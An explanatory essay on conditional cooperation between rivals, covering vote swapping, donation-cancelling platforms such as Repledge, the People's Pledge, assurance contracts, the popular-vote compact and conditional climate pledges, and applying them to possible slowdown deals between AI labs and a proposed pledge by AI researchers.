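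The Independent reported that 10,000 votes were swapped through Swap My Vote in Britain's 2015 general election. The site's founder, Tom de Grunwald, spoke of "thousands of people" in Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to ‘Vote Swap’ as Brits Forced to Game* (2024). He described the site as non-partisan but said that almost all its users were progressives, as one would expect if swapping works mainly between partial allies. The Canadian site VotePair.ca claimed 2,800 swaps in the 2008 federal election and 1,713 in 2011.

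Vote-swapping sites have used different ratios. Make Mine Count traded one vote for one and ended up with about 800 Clinton supporters it could not match. Trump Traders paired each third-party supporter with two Clinton supporters and had more third-party supporters than it could match. The ratio that would have matched everyone was presumably between one and two Clinton supporters for each third-party supporter.

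Sign-ups are a poor measure of how many votes change. West found that of the 2,319 people who created an account on Make Mine Count, 1,659 were eligible and the site matched 600 of them into 300 pairs. Only 362 people both sent and received a message. In a random sample of 100 message exchanges, about 86 percent of people were willing to swap, and most of the others had forgotten about the site and voted early. Since a swap needs two willing people, West estimated that 73 percent of the pairs in contact swapped, which gave Clinton 132 votes in swing states.

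West found one person in the sample who had promised to swap and then reneged. The share of swappers who cheated may be higher than 1 percent, because someone who quietly broke a promise would have had no reason to mention it in a message.

*A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping* (Coppock 2018) provides the best evidence on whether swaps change votes. Coppock expected a small effect, because anyone willing to vote for Clinton in return for a stranger's vote in a safe state presumably cares a lot about stopping Trump and would probably vote for Clinton anyway. To test this, Coppock worked with the site Trump Traders and randomly chose 500 of 4,500 third-party supporters to leave unmatched. As far as those 500 could tell, the site had simply failed to find them a partner. The other 4,000 went through the usual process.

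After the election, 25 percent of the unmatched group reported voting for Clinton, compared with 57 percent of the others. Coppock suggests that some swappers may have felt mildly obligated to their partner, or felt that the swap gave them permission to vote against their first choice. Only 54 percent of those surveyed thought people on such sites could be trusted to keep their word, so some may have kept their own promises while doubting that their partners would.

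The experiment has serious limits. Only 218 people answered the survey, so if both groups responded at similar rates, the 25 percent figure is based on about two dozen people. The answers about swapping are also hard to interpret. In the group the site tried to match, 37 percent said they had completed a swap, but so did 15 percent of the unmatched group. Coppock divides the 32-point effect by 37 percent to estimate that a completed swap raised the chance of voting for Clinton by as much as 86.5 points. Dividing by the 22-point difference between the groups would give an impossible 145 points. Some people may have misreported what they did, or being matched may have changed votes even when no swap followed.

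The survey also covered only swing-state participants, so it provides no evidence on whether the Clinton supporters in safe states cast the third-party votes they had promised.

These results help in judging claims that swaps have decided elections. Benefits and Work quotes a *New Scientist* article on the 2001 British general election. In Cheadle, the Liberal Democrats beat the Conservatives by 33 votes after 47 Labour supporters had agreed online to vote for them. In South Dorset, Labour won by 153 after 185 pledges. If everyone kept their promise, but a quarter would have voted that way without a swap, as in Coppock's unmatched group, then swaps moved about 35 votes in Cheadle, just enough to change the result, and about 139 in South Dorset, too few to do so.

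Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and with it the presidency. If matching had affected Nader's supporters as strongly as it affected Coppock's subjects, sites would have needed to sign up about 1,700 more of them to reverse that result. This is less than 2 percent of the 97,488 votes Nader received in Florida, according to the A-Mark Foundation's *What Was Ralph Nader’s Potential Impact on the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* (2014).

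## Can opponents cancel their spending as well as their votes?

Political donors have an advantage over people who swap votes because a third party can hold their money and make sure it goes where they agreed. In 2012 law professor Eric Zolt and two colleagues proposed a website called Repledge that would do this for supporters of opposing candidates. Each supporter would pledge money to a candidate and choose a charity. Repledge would cancel equal sums from the two sides and send them to the charities, and only the surplus would reach a candidate.

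The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, gave an example in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). If supporters pledge $1,000 to Candidate X and $700 to Candidate Y, charities receive $1,400 ($700 from each side), X receives the remaining $300 and Y receives nothing. X is $300 ahead of Y, as it would be if the candidates had received all the money.

Donors don't need partners who give the same amount. If 10 people pledge $100 each to X and 20 people pledge $20 each to Y, then Y's $400 cancels 40 percent of X's $1,000, so each of X's supporters gives $60 to X and $40 to charity. Pledging would last one or two weeks, with a hold on each donor's card, and nobody could withdraw a pledge.

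This rule preserves the difference between the candidates' funds but not the ratio. Suppose one side pledges $10 million and the other $8 million. A reader of Neyman's *Status update*, which describes a later attempt at the same idea, pointed out that a candidate who could have run 80 ads against 100 would now run none against 20. The reader suggested dividing the $2 million surplus 10 to 8 instead. But if each candidate also had $500 million from other sources, their funds would be nearly equal with or without the deal.

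The problem becomes serious only if the platform succeeds, because a determined partisan gains more by staying out as more donors join. A reader of *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a discussion of another such platform, imagined supporters of each side pledging $1 billion and cancelling all of it. One donor who then gave $1 million directly to a candidate would pay for the only advertising in the race.

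### The FEC's two decisions

Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, and FEC rules restrict them from helping candidates raise money. In March 2012 Zolt asked the FEC whether Repledge would break these rules. The commission's lawyers drafted competing answers. The first, in the FEC's *Public Comments on Draft Advisory Opinions* (2012), would have allowed the site. Draft B, which the FEC released under the same title a few days later, would have prohibited it.

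The FEC had previously let companies process donations on the theory that this was like delivering a parcel or paying a bill. Draft B distinguished Repledge from those companies, calling it an "elaborate fundraising device" because nearly every round of pledges would end with money going to a candidate. Repledge also planned to leave the payments to a company such as PayPal. That kept Repledge from being an illegal conduit for donations, but it made it harder to claim that the site was merely a payment service.

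Whether Repledge would have raised money for candidates depends on what its users would have done without it. In the FEC's example, if users would have given the $1,700 directly to the campaigns, the campaigns end up with $1,400 less. If they would have given nothing, and joined only because they liked the idea of helping charity, Candidate X gains $300.

The FEC has six commissioners and needs four votes to issue an opinion. On 10 May three voted for the first draft and three against, according to the FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2012). A third draft also failed 3–3, supported by the three who had opposed the first and opposed by the three who had supported it. The commissioners did not vote on Draft B that day, and Repledge did not get an opinion.

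Zolt asked again in August 2015. In the *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request* (2015), he argued that the site was, if anything, doing campaigns "a disservice", and said it would not operate without FEC approval. The commission approved the site that November for the two main parties' 2016 presidential nominees.

The FEC reasoned that a pledge was only a conditional promise, and in 1979 Congress had removed promises from the legal definition of a contribution. Repledge would work for donors, not campaigns, and charge them a fee of about 1 percent. It would treat both candidates identically, announce the matching rule in advance and publish the totals so that donors could check the sums.

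### From approval to actual donors

Repledge appears never to have handled a real pledge. When Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) tried the site, it was a demonstration with hypothetical money. Eric Neyman, then a graduate student, later spoke to two of the founders and reports in *Getting money out of politics and into charity* that they never got past testing. They told him that the parties would very likely sue a site that took their money, and that the FEC's ruling left room for argument. Zolt roughly estimated that creating something similar would cost $250,000, which Neyman expected to be mostly legal fees.

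One reader of *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project* recalled that Repledge had "launched" in 2012 and then fizzled. The launch was probably the demonstration, since Zolt was still waiting for permission to operate three years later.

Neyman's own project, Pact, also struggled to find donors. His team bought the email addresses of several thousand people who had given to campaigns. The team sent about 2,000 emails and received five survey replies, all from Democrats, three of whom said they were interested. Pact eventually ended, mostly because it was nobody's first priority, according to Neyman.

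The idea looks much more popular in surveys. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to deals between political opponents, such as a Democrat and a Republican both redirecting their donations to an animal shelter. But people with stronger views, who are presumably also more likely to donate, were less willing. Respondents' main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side. Telling people that legislators trade votes made them less willing to take part, though Pelc had expected it to make the idea seem normal.

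Pelc's results are weak evidence that people would use such a site, because survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Pact's five replies are not much better evidence that they wouldn't, since about seven in eight recipients never opened the email.

### The People's Pledge

Donors who cancel their gifts to candidates can still pay for ads through outside groups, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, the candidates tried to keep such groups off the air.

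Republican senator Scott Brown and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, signed the People's Pledge in January 2012. Neither could order outside groups to stop running ads, so they agreed to penalise whichever candidate an ad helped. If an outside group ran a broadcast or online ad that supported Brown or attacked Warren, Brown's campaign would pay half the ad's cost to a charity of Warren's choice. Warren accepted the same terms.

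The penalty was harsher than it looked. A group that spent $100,000 on ads for Brown would cost his campaign $50,000, which would still leave him ahead if both could buy equally useful advertising for the same price. But broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election, so a campaign's dollar buys more airtime than an outside group's. A payment also showed voters that a candidate's allies had broken the deal. Brown's campaign paid roughly $35,000 during the race, nearly all of it because of ads by the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group.

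Outside groups mostly stayed off television and radio, though the pledge did not cover leaflets or canvassing. Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on political money, later found that outside groups accounted for about a tenth of spending in the Massachusetts race, compared with roughly half or more in three other expensive Senate races that year, in Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin.

The pledge probably explains some of that gap, but perhaps not all. Brown and Warren together raised about $70 million, so even heavy outside spending would have been a smaller share of the total than in most states. Candidates who could raise that much also needed less outside help, which may be why they were willing to sign.

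Candidates rejected similar pledges in later races. In the Massachusetts special election of 2013, the Republican Gabriel Gomez turned down one offered by the Democrat Ed Markey. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, his opponent, Jeanne Shaheen, proposed the pledge and this time he rejected it. A ban on outside ads applies equally to both candidates, but it hurts the one who expects more outside help. That candidate has little reason to sign unless refusing would lose votes.

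### When donors disagree about almost everything

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives a more general account of these bargains. He uses the term for any trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both approve of Oxfam, which fights poverty. They agree to give it their combined $2,000 instead, because each would rather help Oxfam than pay for two campaigns that cancel out.

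The trade does not require equal budgets. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 to match Rebecca and still give $9,000 to gun control. If the gun control charity were twice as effective per dollar as Rebecca's, Christopher could match her $1,000 with $500.

They don't have to agree on how effective the charities are, either. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two $1,000 donations as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. If they thought the two campaigns were equally effective, they should prefer Oxfam as long as a dollar there does any good at all.

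Ord acknowledges that opposing campaigns may do some good that both sides recognise, such as informing the public. Cancelling them would lose that benefit, but Ord expects it to be small compared with what a good charity could do with the money.

### Pledges of money that nobody planned to give

Rebecca and Christopher are coworkers who learned of each other's plans before anyone suggested a trade. Strangers on a website have no such evidence of what the other would do without one. In *Counterfactual Trust*, the blogger jefftk (2014) distinguishes whether a partner will do what they promise from whether they would have done it anyway. A site that holds the money can confirm only that partners do what they promise.

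This lets a party inflate its baseline by claiming to have planned more effort than it did, so that giving up the extra effort counts as a concession. Likewise, if one of the neighbours who agreed not to vote had never meant to, that neighbour would have given up nothing and still removed a real vote from the other side.

Readers described the same trick in response to DuelGood's *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell*. DuelGood, a newer platform, redirects opposing political donations to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Suppose Christopher really was going to give $500 to gun control. Rebecca was going to give $500 to charity anyway, and although she supports gun rights, she would never have donated to that cause. She pledges the $500 to gun rights, and the platform matches her with Christopher.

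| | Gun rights | Gun control | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest pledge, no deal** | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| **Honest pledge, with deal** | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Inflated pledge, no deal** | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| **Inflated pledge, with deal** | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Rebecca's false pledge takes $500 from gun control and costs her nothing. Christopher has redirected his own donation to charity, which he could have done without her. The accounts look the same as they would if she had been honest.

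Honest donors can tolerate some inflated pledges. Suppose Christopher values a dollar for gun control as much as a dollar kept from gun rights, and four times as much as a dollar for charity. For each dollar he pledges, an honest match gains him the equivalent of 50 cents for gun control, since the two campaign dollars cancel and two dollars go to charity. A match with an inflated pledge loses him 75 cents, since he gives up a dollar for gun control and gets only a dollar for charity in return. He should join only if he expects at least 60 percent of his matches to be honest. As donors like Christopher leave, the share of inflated pledges rises, which drives out donors who were willing to accept slightly more risk.

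Some people would cheat to send more money to charity, not to help their party. A left-leaning reader of Neyman's update who preferred giving to charity said they would pledge to the Republican if Democrats were pledging much more. Their money would then almost certainly be matched with an equal sum from a Democrat, and both sums would go to charity.

#### Deposits

Requiring the money in advance makes a false pledge riskier. If Rebecca's $500 isn't matched, it goes to a gun rights group that she never meant to fund. If she got the money back instead, she could bluff without risking it. Repledge's irrevocable card holds would have made false pledges riskier in the same way.

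A reader who suggested this to DuelGood also explained how to get around it. Someone who already plans to give $500 to gun rights and $500 to charity can pledge only the first $500. If that pledge is matched and goes to charity, they give the other $500 to gun rights. If it isn't matched, they give the other $500 to charity. Either way, both causes get what the donor planned to give, and a match may also take $500 from gun control. A person who cares only about charity could wait to see whether their pledge was going unmatched, then have a friend pledge the same amount to the other side.

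Neyman considered sending half of every pledge to the donor's chosen candidate, whether or not it was matched. Someone who cared only about charity would gain nothing by pledging $100, because even a full match would send $50 of their money and $50 of an opponent's to charity, the same total as donating the $100 directly. But the rule would halve the amount that honest donors could redirect to charity, and it wouldn't stop someone who also cared a little about the election. Neyman guessed that it was not worth adopting, except perhaps at a nominal rate such as 5 percent.

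#### Past records and caps

A platform could ask for proof of past donations. US campaigns must try to identify and report everyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, so the platform could limit each person's pledge to what they gave last time. A reader of Neyman's first post thought such evidence would help build trust early on, but warned that requiring it would leave fewer people to match.

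Requiring a record of past donations would exclude honest first-time donors and still admit people who gave last time but had decided to stop. If donors expected the rule to last, they would also have a reason to give more now so that they could cancel more later. AI companies that agreed to cut spending from past levels would have the same incentive to spend more before the agreement began.

A flat cap on each pledge limits the damage one person can do. Repledge would not have let anyone pledge more than the legal contribution limit. But a cap doesn't change the share of pledges that are false, and whether an honest donor should join depends on that share.

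The People's Pledge instead capped the effort itself. Brown and Warren set the permitted level of outside advertising at zero, rather than promising to cut it by some amount from what they had expected. Anyone who saw an ad could therefore tell that it broke the deal, whatever the candidates had planned. Their plans still mattered when they decided whether to sign, because a candidate who expected no outside help could offer to give it up without losing anything.

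## How do "I will if you will" pledges work?

Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren only had to agree with each other on their pledge. When many people have to act together, each also has to decide how many others must join before they will act. An assurance contract is a set of conditional pledges that fixes this number in advance and binds the signers only once that many have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they return donors' money if a campaign misses its target.

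### The town and the dike

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that is about to flood. A dike six feet high will save it, but a lower one is useless. Each resident can help to build the dike or stay at home, with these payoffs:

| | Others stay at home | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident stays at home** | 0 | 950 |
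| **Resident helps** | −100 | 900 |

The resident does better by staying at home in both columns. If the others stay at home, helping is wasted effort, and if they help, the resident gets a dry house without working. Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly take advantage of neighbours who help. The town could still flood, because each resident might wrongly expect the others to stay at home.

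The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. The −100 then becomes 0. But the second column doesn't change, so a resident still gains 50 by staying at home while the others build.

The mayor could go further and build only if everyone signs up. Nobody can then stay at home while the others build, so a resident gets 900 by signing if everyone else signs, and nothing by refusing. But this gives every resident a veto, and the plan can fail just because residents are pessimistic. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects one neighbour to refuse has a reason to refuse too.

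### Paying people when the contract fails

In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. "Dominant" means that signing is the best choice whatever the others do.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800, so the organiser asks each of them for $80. Suppose the organiser also promises each signer a $5 bonus if the contract fails. Someone who expects the other nine to sign then gains $20 by signing, and someone who expects the contract to fail gains $5. Either would gain nothing by refusing. Even pessimists therefore sign, so the contract succeeds and the organiser pays no bonus.

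The organiser pays each signer *F* if fewer than *K* people sign. If at least *K* sign, each signer pays *S* and everyone gets a project worth *V* to them. When *K* is the whole group, each person does better by signing, whatever the others do, as long as *F* is above zero and *V* is greater than *S*.

If *K* is smaller, some people can benefit without paying. If nine signatures were enough in the example, at about $89 each, anyone who expected all nine others to sign would do better by refusing. Tabarrok shows that the project should still go ahead, because the bonus attracts signers whenever people expect failure, but someone will benefit from the project without paying for it.

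A bigger difficulty is that organisers rarely know how much each person values the project. Tabarrok analyses a case where these values are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the most profitable terms for the organiser succeed only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to provide. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that under this kind of uncertainty the money raised grows only with the square root of the number of people, so a hundred times as many people would raise only ten times as much.

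Bonuses seem to help in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put 280 students into groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and could see the pledges as they came in. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, and the total was always well above 300. If a group fell short, everyone got their money back, and in some versions also a bonus of 20 percent of what they had pledged.

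| | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund only** | 43.5% | 86 |
| **Bonus on all pledges** | 60.5% | 29 |
| **Bonus on first-minute pledges only** | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could easily be chance, but the early bonus cost the organiser less. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22 percent of students had pledged nothing, compared with about 8 percent when there was a bonus. Without a bonus, successful campaigns had raised an average of 209 by the halfway point, compared with 129 for failed ones. This suggests that students watched what the others were doing and gave up if the campaign looked hopeless.

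Offering a bonus may also reassure people about the project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) show in *Signaling Quality* that a bonus can be a sign of a good project, presumably because an organiser who expected to fail would not want to owe everyone money.

Using a bonus to get AI companies to slow down would be harder. The funder would have to offer enough to interest a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter. If every company had to sign and one refused, the funder would also owe money to all the others.

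### Letting people set their own conditions

An assurance contract has the same threshold for everyone, but people differ in how many others must join before they will act. Economists have designed schemes in which each person states their own condition, and the outcome is the largest set of promises that can all hold at once.

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested a simple version of these pledges on 195 people, mostly students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest. Each investment gave six points to every member of the group, including the investor. An investor therefore lost four points but gave the other four members 24 between them. If nobody invested, each member ended the round with 10 points, and if everyone did, each had 30.

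In some groups, each person simply chose whether to invest. In the others, each person chose a number from 0 to 5, meaning "I will invest if at least this many others do". Since there were only four others, choosing 5 meant refusing. A computer then found the largest group of investors that met all its members' conditions. For example, if three people chose 2, one chose 4 and one chose 5, the first three invested. If all five chose 4, either everyone or nobody investing would meet their conditions, so the computer selected the larger group and everyone invested.

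This makes it safe to offer, because someone who invests with at least one other person gets at least 12 points, compared with 10 if nobody invests. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, prove that if people adjust their offers over time and stick to safe ones, the group can settle only on an outcome where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

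In the last ten rounds, people invested 93 percent of the time when they could set conditions and 60 percent when they could not. In other groups, each person had a one in five chance of getting nothing from the investments, and nobody knew who else was in that position. Among those who benefited, the rates were 81 percent with conditions and 53 percent without. But cooperation in these groups fell sharply at the end, partly because some people tried to take advantage of the others, which left everyone's conditions unmet.

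Even when the scheme works, it can let one person free ride. If four people each pledge to invest if three others do, and the fifth refuses, the four invest and get 24 points each, while the fifth gets 34. None of the four can gain by pulling out, because that would end the arrangement and leave them with 10 each.

A later experiment by Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, had less encouraging results. It let people offer different amounts, in the form "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*". When people knew how much the others valued the project, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than with plain voluntary giving. Voluntary giving did just as well when people didn't know this, and rival companies usually don't know how much the others stand to gain from a deal.

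In all these experiments, a computer carried out the promises, so the results show whether people will make conditional offers but not whether they would keep them.

### A deal between three labs

Suppose three AI labs are considering cutting the compute they use to make models more capable. Each announces the percentage it will cut and what it wants from the others.

| | Offer | Condition | If every lab does as it offers |
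|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | Cut 40 | B and C each cut at least 30 | Both cut 30 |
| **Lab B** | Cut 30 | A and C cut at least 30 on average | They average 35 |
| **Lab C** | Cut 30 | A cuts at least 40 | A cuts 40 |

Every condition holds, so A cuts 40 and B and C each cut 30. Now suppose C demands a cut of 50 from A, while the terms of A's and B's pledges stay the same. A has offered only 40, so C's promise lapses. A needed 30 from C, so A's promise lapses too. With neither rival cutting anything, B also withdraws, and no cuts are made.

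The labs can protect a deal against this by adding fallback offers. Suppose A would cut 25 if the others each cut at least 20, B would cut 20 if the others averaged at least 20, and C would cut 20 if A cut at least 20. When C's main condition fails, C reduces its cut to 20. A then reduces its cut to 25, and B, whose rivals now average 22.5, reduces its cut to 20. All three fallback conditions hold, so the labs still make cuts, though smaller ones.

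*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general version of these pledges for countries that want to cut emissions. Each country passes a law that states how much it will do for any level of effort by the others. As long as no country offers less when the others do more, there is always exactly one largest set of actions that satisfies every law. The procedure for finding it starts with every country's highest offer, reduces any offer whose condition fails, and repeats until all the remaining conditions hold.

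In one example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut globally, up to 10 gigatonnes. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the global total reaches 30. Together the cuts total 34, so all four offers take effect without a treaty. A country could also promise something other than carbon cuts, such as lower tariffs or money for a fund.

Someone still has to work out the result and announce it. In the three-lab deal, the labs would also keep their promises if they all did nothing, because no lab's condition would have been met. They therefore need to agree on a single date for all the cuts to start.

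The parties also have to show each other their terms. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that this may be impractical, and that the parties may express their commitments in incompatible ways. A lab that offered to cut its compute by 40 percent might have to reveal how much it had planned to use, and its rivals might measure compute differently.

### Fear and temptation

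Conditional promises can work better than unconditional ones because they give the other side a reason to cooperate. In the earlier contest, where two rivals could each spend 10 or 25, B still does best by spending 25 if A promises to spend 10 whatever happens. If A instead binds itself to spend 10 when B does and 25 otherwise, B nets 40 by spending 10 and only 25 by spending 25, so it spends 10. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise says that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

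This works only if A's promise is binding and A can see what B spends. If each rival merely announces that it will spend 10 if the other does, neither has to fear acting alone. But once both have agreed, each can still gain by secretly spending 25.

Repledge's holds on donors' cards would have removed this temptation, but nobody can place a similar hold on a lab's promise not to do certain research. The lab has to keep that promise every day, long after it has seen the others sign.

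### The compact that needs 270 electors

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an assurance contract between American states. Each member promises to give all its Electoral College votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, even if that candidate loses in the state. The promise takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, which is enough to decide the election.

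A state that did this alone could help elect a candidate its own voters had rejected. The threshold removes that risk, so states can join early without changing how they vote.

Virginia joined the National Popular Vote compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners*). This brought the total to 222 electoral votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia, according to the organisers' page *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. The total was still 222 after the November midterms, but Democratic gains in state governments may help the compact (Williams, 2026, *National Popular Vote Compact Moves Closer to 270 Votes*).

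The remaining 48 votes may be the hardest to get. Kamala Harris won all 19 of the current members in 2024. The organisers' most promising targets include Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where presidential elections are often close. These states get a lot of attention from candidates because of the present system, so they have more to lose from changing it than California or Massachusetts does. An assurance contract lets willing parties sign without risk, but it gives reluctant ones no new reason to join.

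The compact also tries to stop states from backing out. If it were in force and the Republican won the national vote while the Democrat won California, California's legislators would be under great pressure to break their promise. The compact therefore applies to an election only if it has enough members on 20 July of that year, and a state that withdraws after that date remains bound until the next president takes office. Stratton (2026), in *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, describes this as a withdrawal lock-in. Courts would have to enforce it, and no state has yet had a reason to test it because the compact has never taken effect.

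### Europe's offer to cut emissions by 30 percent

In 2007 the leaders of the European Union (EU) agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries committed to "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2007).

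The EU hoped its offer would encourage a global agreement, but the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 produced no binding one. The EU repeated the offer a month later, according to Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010). In May 2010 the European Commission judged the conditions "clearly not met" in its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). The offer was still open in November 2011, and the EU had no plans to relax its terms, according to Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*. The Climate Policy Info Hub attributes the failure of the 30 percent target to the lack of a new international agreement.

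Anyone can add up a group of states' electoral votes to see whether they reach 270, but there was no such test for whether another country's effort was "comparable". That country might have offered the same percentage cut from a different starting year, or a cut that cost the same per person. The EU would decide for itself whether this was good enough, so other governments could not be sure what they would get in return. Heitzig and colleagues argue that few national pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement are conditional, and that most of the conditions are too vague to have much effect. An AI company that offers to slow down if its rivals do something "comparable" would have the same problem.

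The offer also became less of a sacrifice. The Commission had estimated in 2008 that the 20 percent target would cost at least €70 billion in 2020. After the recession cut emissions, it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30 percent cut at €81 billion. The EU could now make the deeper cut for only €11 billion more than it had first expected to pay for the smaller one, so other countries might reasonably have wondered whether it would make the deeper cut anyway.

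Better wording might not have been enough to make the EU's offer work, because the EU had already promised the first 20 percent unconditionally. Costly cuts by other countries would have gained only another ten percentage points from it. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that countries that have already acted have less left to offer.

### A pledge for AI researchers

A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the assurance contract to employees of AI companies. Each signer would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab signed the same pledge. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

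Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Its author wanted feedback and hoped someone else might organise the pledge.

The plan starts with a survey asking lab employees what terms they would accept. If enough were interested, a secure website would then collect pledges under real names but keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. In the meantime, it would publish the number of signers at each lab, without identifying the labs. The author thinks that even an unsuccessful pledge could be useful, because signing it would be stronger evidence of concern than signing an open letter.

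Published totals might reassure people who were afraid of being the only one. They could also discourage people if the pledge started slowly, as low early contributions seem to have done in the crowdfunding experiment. Because the pledge needs *N* signers at every lab, the least willing workforce can block it. If 500 people signed at each of six labs and only three at the seventh, nobody would stop work. The author asks whether a version without the Chinese labs would still be worthwhile, since their employees might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs.

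Researchers in the United States would take serious risks too. An employer could fire them for walking out, and some could not afford months without pay. Someone on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the country were educated abroad, though some of them are now citizens or permanent residents. These risks arise when the pledge succeeds, so the threshold reduces them only in so far as a lab would find it harder to fire 500 people than five.

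Signing could be risky even if the pledge never took effect. The website would have to check that each signer worked at a frontier lab without letting the employer find out. The author sees no completely safe way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, so a walkout might not slow it much. The author replied that the labs still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may soon no longer have a major effect. The labs' growing use of AI agents for research makes this concern more pressing.

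The pledge also includes no means of enforcement. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and nervous signers would be most likely to do so when the published totals showed that the pledge was about to take effect. Once it did, the website would publish the signers' names. That would put some pressure on them to stop work, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether someone who still came to the office was doing only safety research. Companies could also use the names to see which employees to persuade. A company could offer the researchers it needed most a large bonus to carry on, and the only penalty for accepting would be damage to their reputations.

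## When does a rival gain by breaking the deal?

Many deals between rivals, like the researchers' pledge, can't be enforced in court, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops holding back too. That penalty comes after the gain, and it works only if the other side finds out while the contest is still going on.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose the two rivals in the contest over 100 compete for a new prize every year. While both hold their spending to 10, each nets 40 a year. If one secretly spends 25, it nets 46.4 that year, but the other then abandons the deal for good. Both spend 25 from then on, and each nets 25 a year. Game theorists call the threat to abandon the deal permanently a grim trigger.

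A rival that cheats therefore gains 6.4 once and loses 15 in every later year. Let *w* be the weight it puts on next year's income compared with this year's, which reflects its impatience and any chance that the contest will stop. A rival that values a dollar next year at 90 cents and sees an 80 percent chance of another round has a *w* of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The later losses are worth 15*w*/(1 − *w*) today. They equal or exceed the gain if *w* is at least (46.4 − 40)/(46.4 − 25), or about 0.30.

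This condition assumes that the other side will cooperate until somebody cheats. A rival that doubts this must also consider the risk of netting only 18.6 if it holds back alone. If it thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to spend 25 from the start, the minimum weight is about 0.46, according to a formula in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016).

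### A breach that nobody notices

If the other side takes *k* rounds to notice, a rival that cheats nets 46.4 in each of those rounds before the penalty starts. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile only if *w* is at least the *k*-th root of 0.30.

| Rounds before the other side responds | Minimum weight on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.90 |

If each round lasts a month and *w* is 0.9, a rival will keep a deal when breaches are discovered within 11 months, and break it when discovery takes 12.

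The victim might notice sooner from its own results. If the rivals share out a market, a breach cuts the victim's winnings from 50 to 28.6, which is easy to notice. If one rival wins everything each round, the victim loses more often, and may need many rounds to tell cheating from bad luck. A secret training run might not affect a rival's results until the new model came out.

### A race that somebody can win for good

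Members of Parliament will vote again next week whoever wins today, but an AI race might end for good if one company got too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One way this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work.

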